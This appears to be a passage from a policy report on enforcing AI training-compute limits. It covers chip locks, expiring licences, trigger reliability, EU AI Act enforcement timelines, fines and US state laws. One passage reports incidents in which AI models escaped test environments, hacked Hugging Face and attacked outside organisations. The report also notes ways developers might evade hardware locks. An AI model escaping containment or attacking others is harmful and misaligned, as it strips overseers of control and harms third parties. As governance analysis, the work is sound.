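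The return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025 had an even simpler trigger. The Security Council adopted Resolution 2231 in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran. It lifted earlier sanctions but let any state in the deal complain of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Permanent members can normally use their veto to block sanctions, but under this arrangement, known as snapback, a veto could only help restore them.

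France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. No court or inspector had to confirm the complaint first. Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid, so its practical effect depended on which governments chose to apply it. An earlier attempt by the United States to start the process, in 2020, failed because most of the Council refused to recognise a complaint from a country that had left the deal two years before.

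| Suspension | Trigger | First review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | official finds an emergency | 5 days after the request | 60 days for the appeal |
| Temporary denial order | official finds a violation imminent | 15 working days after the appeal | 180 days, renewable |
| Provisional suspension in sport | positive laboratory test | prompt, with no fixed number of days | target of six months for the first ruling |
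| Snapback of UN sanctions | complaint by a state in the deal | none | none; lifting them again takes a new resolution |

The doping rule is a better model for a training limit than snapback, because a measurement triggers it and a second measurement can correct the first. Snapback was designed for states that could not agree on a judge, and if a training limit worked the same way, a rival's accusation could halt a run. Following the doping rule, the law might suspend a developer's training permit whenever the power records and the chip records for a site both show computing above the limit. The developer could get the permit back by showing that the chips had been doing work other than training.

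### Chips that block further training

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that would enforce a limit without an official having to act. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

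Training spreads over thousands of chips, so the size of a run can't be measured from any single chip. In Petrie and colleagues' design, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations had gone into it. The next chip would add its own operations to the count and pass the receipt on. The processors could add up the total without counting any operation twice by tracing the receipts back to the model's random starting point. They would then block any operation that took the total over the limit, including one that merged the results of two smaller runs. The count would both trigger the block and serve as the evidence for it. The design builds no appeal into the chip, so a developer that disputed the count would have to persuade whoever controls the rules to change them.

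A second method uses signed licences that expire. The chip runs large training jobs only while it holds a current licence, and the authority suspends a developer by not renewing it. This works better than a stop signal because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block the signal, but blocking messages wouldn't keep the licence from expiring.

The length of the licence then determines how quickly a suspension takes effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that the guarantee processor could require a software update every three months. If licences also lasted three months, and the developer in the example breach renewed just before the authority found the run in month 3, it could keep training until month 6 and finish the model. With weekly licences, it could continue for at most seven more days.

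When a license expires, the chip can slow down instead of switching off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days instead of three to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Another design in the survey spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down and needs a signed renewal. Ten thousand of these locks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

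Ansari puts on-chip counting, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences in the third of four readiness classes, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Existing H100s count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. One estimate in the survey is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Work that began in December 2026 would therefore produce a usable system between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

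Developers could still use older chips to evade the system for some time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and a large training run might use 100,000, or 0.5% of them.

The developer would also have physical possession of the locked chips. Ansari argues that the locks needn't be perfect, as long as they make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leave visible traces if a state attacks them. The first condition alone is hard to meet for a frontier developer. With $9.6 billion to gain and 100,000 chips to unlock, the developer in the example could spend up to $96,000 per chip, more than the price of an H100, before counting the fine. Its best hope would be a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once, since editing the circuits of individual chips is too slow to repeat thousands of times.

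The closest working equivalent in 2026 is a cloud company's power to suspend a customer's account, which Ansari rates as deployable now and widely used. A law could require cloud companies to suspend any customer that passed the limit without a permit, but this would not reach developers that own their data centres or rent computing power abroad.

In a 2026 survey, Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that there is little time to introduce them because they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, in another 2026 survey, are more confident about enforcement at known sites. Six of the eight proposals they compare include a kill-switch or an expiring licence, and if those fail, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building. But they think a developer or state trying to hide 10,000 to 100,000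 H100s might succeed. At a hidden site, the only form of suspension that would help is a lock already on the chips.

### How reliable the trigger has to be

The rule for weighing mistaken interim orders applies to automatic suspension too. Let q be the chance that a run which sets off the trigger really breaks the limit. If a wrongful stop costs C and a missed breach costs H, suspension is justified when

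q > C / (C + H)

An official can estimate q separately for each case. An automatic rule has to rely on the trigger's general record, which depends on three numbers: the share of all runs that break the limit (b), the share of breaches that the trigger catches (s) and the share of lawful runs that it flags by mistake (f). Then

q = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Breaches are probably rare, so b is small, and even a low false-alarm rate can outweigh it. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 runs a year break the limit.

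| Trigger | Lawful runs stopped | Breaches stopped | Chance that a stopped run is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% false alarms | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| One check, 1% false alarms | 10 | 9 | 48% |
| Two independent checks, 5% false alarms each | 2–3 | 8 | 77% |
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Requiring two checks to agree, as drug testing in sport does with a second sample, prevents more wrongful suspensions than a fivefold improvement in a single check, but it misses one more breach. The two checks must be able to fail independently, because two estimates based on the same faulty power meter would both be wrong.

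No published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use, according to Ansari. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody at the test sites was trying to fool it. Telling training from other work is also easier than telling a forbidden run from a permitted one. On present evidence, a trigger based on outside signals alone probably belongs near the top of the table.

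The cost C depends mostly on how soon someone corrects the mistake. In the example, each day of a wrongful halt during training costs about $16 million in lost profit and $5 million in idle chips. The next table shows how likely a breach must be to justify stops of three different lengths. It uses two values for H, the harm from a missed breach, because nobody has a credible figure for it.

| Time until a reviewer ends a wrongful stop | Cost of the stop ($bn) | Chance needed if H is $1bn | Chance needed if H is $10bn |
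|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.15 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 56% | 11% |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 28% |

If a trigger is right only 15% of the time, a one-week stop can be justified even at the lower value of H, but a six-month stop can't be at either value. A legislature that can't improve the trigger can therefore still make automatic suspension defensible by speeding up the review.

Compensation moves the cost of a mistaken stop from the developer to the state, but it doesn't change this balance for society as a whole. The state can afford it only if the trigger rarely stops runs by mistake. If every run were as large as the one in the example, 50 mistaken one-week stops a year would cost the state about $7.5 billion, while one would cost $150 million.

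A partial suspension lowers C directly. The authority could freeze only the suspect run and leave the developer's other training and existing products alone. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar minimum for locked chips. Under their "baseline ruleset", a chip without a valid licence would still work in small clusters and run approved models. They warn that a loophole in this guarantee would be hard to fix later, because owners would have no reason to install an update that closed it.

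All this assumes that the alternative to stopping the run is to do nothing. An official could also spend a few days checking the alert before ordering a stop. Checking first avoids stopping lawful runs but lets a real breach continue. With the 15% trigger, stopping first is better only if a real breach does more than about $120 million of harm for each day of checking. In the third month of a six-month run, a few days of checking probably do little harm, since nobody is using the model yet. At a site with 100,000 H100s, however, a run can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, and one only slightly above that limit could finish before an official started checking. An automatic trigger therefore suits short runs and the last days of long ones, while an official's order suits the earlier stages of a long run.

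### The example breach with a stop at month 3

Suppose a suspension takes effect at month 3 of the example breach, halfway through training. The developer has no customers yet, so if the suspension holds, it earns nothing from the model. With the same 0.8 chance as before that the stop happens and survives review, the expected gain in billions of dollars is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 9.62 = 1.9

The developer's remaining gain comes entirely from cases in which the trigger misses the run or a reviewer wrongly lifts the suspension. A fine after five years has an expected cost of $7.6 billion and leaves the developer $5.6 billion worse off, the same result as with an interim order that takes effect by month 6.

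Acting at month 3 instead of just before sales begin leaves room for delay and for uncertainty in the measurement. In the example, the two-year lead corresponds to a training run of about nine times the limit. At a steady pace, that run passes the limit after 20 days and reaches four and a half times the limit by month 3. The evidence would then be sufficient even if the authority's estimate might be twice the true figure, and the authority would have had ten weeks since the breach to gather it.

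With the five-year fine in place, the trigger doesn't have to be very sensitive, because a breach becomes unprofitable once the chance of a lasting suspension exceeds 21%. Without any fine, a suspended developer would lose only its wasted training costs, about $0.45 billion by month 3, so the suspension would have to succeed in about 95% of cases to deter a breach.

The suspension also has to last. If it lapses after six months, like a denial order that the authority fails to renew, the developer resumes at month 9, finishes at month 12 and sells the model until month 30, which is still worth $6.9 billion. The expected gain rises to $7.5 billion, almost exactly the expected cost of the fine, so nearly all the deterrence is gone. The review can be quick and the suspension long, as long as the review can confirm the suspension as well as end it.

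### Who controls the switch

Lawyers mainly object that punishing first and hearing the case later denies due process. Before 2000, holders of aviation certificates had no separate way to challenge the FAA's claim of an emergency. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, pilots' unions and airlines backed the law that introduced the five-day review as a way to "provide due process to certificate holders where now none exists". American courts do allow the hearing to come afterwards in urgent cases. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they weigh the private interest, the risk of error and the public interest, which is close to comparing C, q and H.

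A written hearing within five days is of limited use if the holder then waits months for a ruling on the facts, as Air Trek did. American rail law puts more of the burden on the government. Under 49 USC 20104, if someone challenges an emergency order and the review isn't finished within 30 days, the order lapses unless the transport secretary confirms in writing that the emergency continues. For a training limit, confirmation by a judge would be a stronger check than confirmation by the government that issued the order.

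Governments may also use the power for other purposes, or decline to use it. In May 2018, during trade talks with China, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, and the settlement followed within a month. A developer with powerful allies could hope for similar help. Ansari describes the opposite dangers, that large AI companies might steer the rules against smaller rivals and that authoritarian governments might use them against critics.

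A fixed rule that treats every chip alike leaves less room for favours and grudges than a licence that an official grants to each developer. Petrie and colleagues would also require several governments to approve any change to the rules. If renewing an expiring licence requires every government's signature, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing, but if one signature is enough, each government can keep its own developers' chips running after a breach. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, but a government that expects to be outvoted may not join. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail, including what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

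Even if the authority is honest, a cyberattack could take the licensing system offline. If the outage lasted longer than a week, chips that need weekly permission would stop everywhere, harming hospitals or banks that relied on them as well as the developers. Longer licences reduce this risk but slow down every suspension. The baseline ruleset would also help, because approved models could keep running.

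Countries that import their chips have a more basic objection. Remote switches would give the few states that make advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing. Ansari expects importers to resist and points out that nuclear inspectors, the usual comparison, work with the consent of member states and can't switch off a reactor from a distance. Petrie and colleagues offer a version without the switch, in which the guarantee processor only records what the chip has done and signs the record. A government could use those records to trigger an emergency order against a developer on its own territory. The developer's chips would keep running until someone enforced the order, but no foreign state could turn them off.

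## How quickly current AI laws could act against a developer

The European Union's AI Act sets no training limit, but it already gives regulators several of the powers they would need to enforce one. It applies to companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These companies' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement.

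### The powers in force since August 2026

Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and it sets the deadline for each request. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), evaluators may ask for the model's weights, source code and every other kind of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

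The Commission can then use *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, to order the developer to meet its basic duties, such as keeping documentation. It can also order steps to reduce a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also order the developer to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. Article 93 calls these orders "requests", but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, described restricting a model's availability as a power for "extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

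The highest fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is more. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, applies this ceiling to every kind of breach, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by refusing to answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) differs, giving a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access. *Article 101* mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so the Commission lacks a clear equivalent of the daily penalties that led Apple to change its App Store terms within two months.

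### The first requests and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a first tool of choice, and says the Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that over 30 companies received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about how they assess and reduce that risk.

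Two incidents in the summer led to a more pointed inquiry. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The inquiry became public on 14 October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

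The dates of the requests to the two companies are unclear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places them in October, but according to Mätzler, developers of the most capable models began answering questions about risk in August. There may have been two rounds, a general one in August and a second about the incidents.

In early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to sources in a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If proceedings open in December, they will come five months after OpenAI's public disclosure. The developer in the example would have almost finished training by then, and it would not have announced its breach.

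Staffing may explain part of the delay. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff in June, including over 40 in its safety unit. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

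### From formal proceedings to the final appeal

Once proceedings are open, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

The rules also simplify access to the file, a step that has slowed many competition cases. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see almost the whole file, but they may not show it to the developer. They have one week to ask the Commission to release more. A company that wants to keep a document secret also has one week to object to its disclosure.

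These limits bind the developer more than the Commission. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for the Commission's decision, not even a target like the 12 months in the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Talks with the developer can prolong the case or end it early. If the developer promises during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer then keeps what it has already earned, as with commitments in competition cases.

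The developer can challenge a decision in court. EU judges can cancel or reduce the fine, but they can also increase it, which gives a developer with a weak case some reason not to appeal.

No case under the AI Act has reached a decision, so any estimate of how long one would take has to rely on cases under other laws. The table starts with the five months from OpenAI's disclosure to the earliest likely opening of proceedings. It then adds the durations of the quickest and slowest of the first DMA cases that ended in fines, the 31 months the General Court took in Meta's DMA case, and the 46 months Google's final Android appeal took.

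| Stage | Length (months) | Total with a quick decision (months) | Total with a slow decision (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to opening of proceedings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opening to decision | 13 or 28 | 18 | 33 |
| General Court | 31 | 49 | 64 |
| Court of Justice | 46 | 95 | 110 |

The whole case would last about eight to nine years. At the example's discount rate of 15%, a fine paid only at the end would be worth between 25% and 31% of its face value on the day the case began.

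Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent, and the Commission's record under it fits within this range. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

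The time limits for fining allow even slower cases. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and if the breach continues, the five years start when it stops. Each investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting any time a decision is before the EU courts. After the fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

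If the developer in the example breach stopped selling the model at month 30, the Commission could impose the fine as late as month 150, twelve and a half years after training began, and a court case could add further delay. A fine paid at month 150 would be worth only 15% of its face value on the day the developer decided to break the training limit. The long time limit stops a developer from escaping a fine by stalling, but it doesn't make the fine an effective deterrent.

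### Interim measures before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find an infringement at first sight, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike the test in EU competition law, this one doesn't require the damage to be irreparable.

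The 21-day minimum applies only to replies to preliminary findings, so an interim order could come sooner. The developer would still have a general right to be heard, but the Commission could set a shorter deadline. The regulation doesn't limit how long an order lasts. The Commission has not publicly announced any interim order under this power. If it learned of the example breach on the first day and took 187 days from the start of the investigation, as it did over WhatsApp, the order would arrive just as sales began.

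A developer might challenge such an order. The regulation provides for interim measures only before proceedings open, so the Commission could lose this option by opening formal proceedings too soon. It would then have to rely on its powers under Article 93.

The second weakness is that Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures among its grounds for a fine, though it does list refusing a measure under Article 93. The Commission could argue that disobeying an interim measure also breaches the Act, or that an interim order to keep a model off the market counts as a measure under Article 93. Until a court agrees, a developer may doubt that disobeying such an order would bring a separate fine.

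The developer could also challenge whether the Commission has the power to impose interim measures. The DMA's interim power is in the law that the European Parliament and the member states adopted, but the Commission wrote Article 5(3) of the AI rules itself, under an authority that covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining a developer and arrangements for evaluating models. A court might find that a power to stop sales goes beyond procedure. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the interim rule only sets when and how it can do so. A court suspended the IMS Health order partly over doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning.

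### Whether the powers reach a model in training

It is harder for regulators to show a prima facie infringement while a model is still in training, because the EU AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point, as well as models developed and used only for scientific research.

Some duties start earlier. A company must notify the Commission when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The threshold is usually 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act gives the company two weeks to notify. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have gone further by signing a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model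 only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run while it is under way, but the size of the run is not itself a breach. A developer could train a model at nine times any limit researchers have proposed and comply fully by filing a notice. If it hid the run, the Commission could fine it for failing to file the notice, but has no express power to halt the training.

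Many developers also use a model in-house before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether this brings the model within the Act. One argument that it does is that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The strongest objection is the Act's research exemption, because developers often use their best models to build better ones. Pistillo concludes that in-house use could trigger the Act unless a company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Work before the first in-house use is arguably outside the Act.

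In-house use can start before training ends. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training, and OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. If Pistillo's reading is right, the Commission might be able to act against a model in its last months of training. It would still be unable to act in the earlier months, when a halt does the most good.

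The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may give the first answer on whether the Act covers testing, because both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. According to Stanciuc, the people behind the Bloomberg report think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies win this argument, a developer whose model is at an earlier stage of training would have an even stronger case. OpenAI might also argue that the Commission can't fine it for an incident in July, because the power to fine did not yet apply then, although the duties did.

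The Commission might still be able to act against a training run indirectly. Article 5(3) lists keeping a model off the market as one example of an interim measure, so others may be possible. An order to reduce systemic risk could also include a pause in training if an evaluation had already raised serious concern. In both cases, the Commission would have to demonstrate a risk.

### The fine ceiling applied to the example breach

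If the EU added a training limit to the AI Act but kept the present penalties, the highest possible fine for a developer with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion. The example breach is worth $9.6 billion to the developer, more than six times that fine, so the developer would profit even if the fine were certain and due on the first day.

At the example's 0.8 chance, the expected penalty is $1.2 billion with no delay and less than $0.6 billion with a five-year delay. Eliminating the delay would therefore cost the developer only about $0.6 billion more. A worldwide order to stop at month 8, with the same 0.8 chance of holding, would cost it about $7 billion.

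The Commission can't order a worldwide stop, because Article 93 covers only the EU market. The third row of the table assumes that a fifth of the extra profit comes from Europe. All results are before training costs.

| What happens | Expected gain today ($bn) | Expected penalty today ($bn) | Result for the developer ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine on the first day, no stop | 9.6 | 1.2 | +8.4 |
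| Maximum fine after five years, no stop | 9.6 | 0.6 | +9.1 |
| The same fine, and withdrawal from the EU at month 8 | 8.2 | 0.6 | +7.7 |
| The same fine, and a worldwide stop at month 8 | 2.7 | 0.6 | +2.1 |
| The same fine, and a worldwide stop by month 6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | +1.4 |

The breach is profitable in every row. With the $20 billion fine used so far, a stop at month 8 was enough to deter the developer. With a $1.5 billion fine, even a worldwide stop before the first sale wouldn't deter it, because the order has a one in five chance of failing. The authority would have to succeed in about 93% of cases to deter the developer, or about 84% if the developer's training costs of $0.9 billion are included.

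The maximum fine rises with turnover, so it is a stronger deterrent for large companies with other businesses than for specialised AI developers. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, which is close to the gain in the example. If the chance of being fined is 0.8, a developer would need a turnover of about $400 billion for an immediate fine to match that gain, and about $850 billion for a fine after five years. As with other fines tied to turnover, growth in turnover during the case offsets a little of the delay's effect.

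The Commission might try to impose several fines. Article 101 lists four kinds of breach, including refusing information and refusing access to a model, but doesn't make clear whether the ceiling applies to each separately. If it does, a developer that committed all four would face fines of up to $6 billion. Without any delay, the expected penalty would be $4.8 billion, half the gain.

Losing access to the European market would cost the developer more than the fine. If a fifth of its $50 billion turnover came from the EU, it would lose $10 billion a year in sales. However, Article 93 refers to restricting or withdrawing "the model", so a developer could withdraw the forbidden model from Europe, keep selling its lawful ones there and use the forbidden one everywhere else.

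### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

American laws have lower penalties, but some apply earlier in a model's development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers as soon as they start training a model above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Pistillo notes that it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a question that the EU's Act leaves open. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

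The penalty for breaking the California law is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The developer in the example makes that much extra profit in about an hour and a half.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state caps training compute, so a developer that published the required documents and reported its incidents could train a model of any size.

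A bill that the US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward in September 2026 would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the example breach counted as one violation from the start of training until month 30, the total would be about $228 million, or 2% of the undiscounted profit. The developer would have to commit 66 violations at once before the daily penalty matched its extra profit of $16.4 million a day. Whether the penalties matched the profit would therefore depend on how a court counted violations, for instance whether it treated each customer or each data centre as a separate one. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it.
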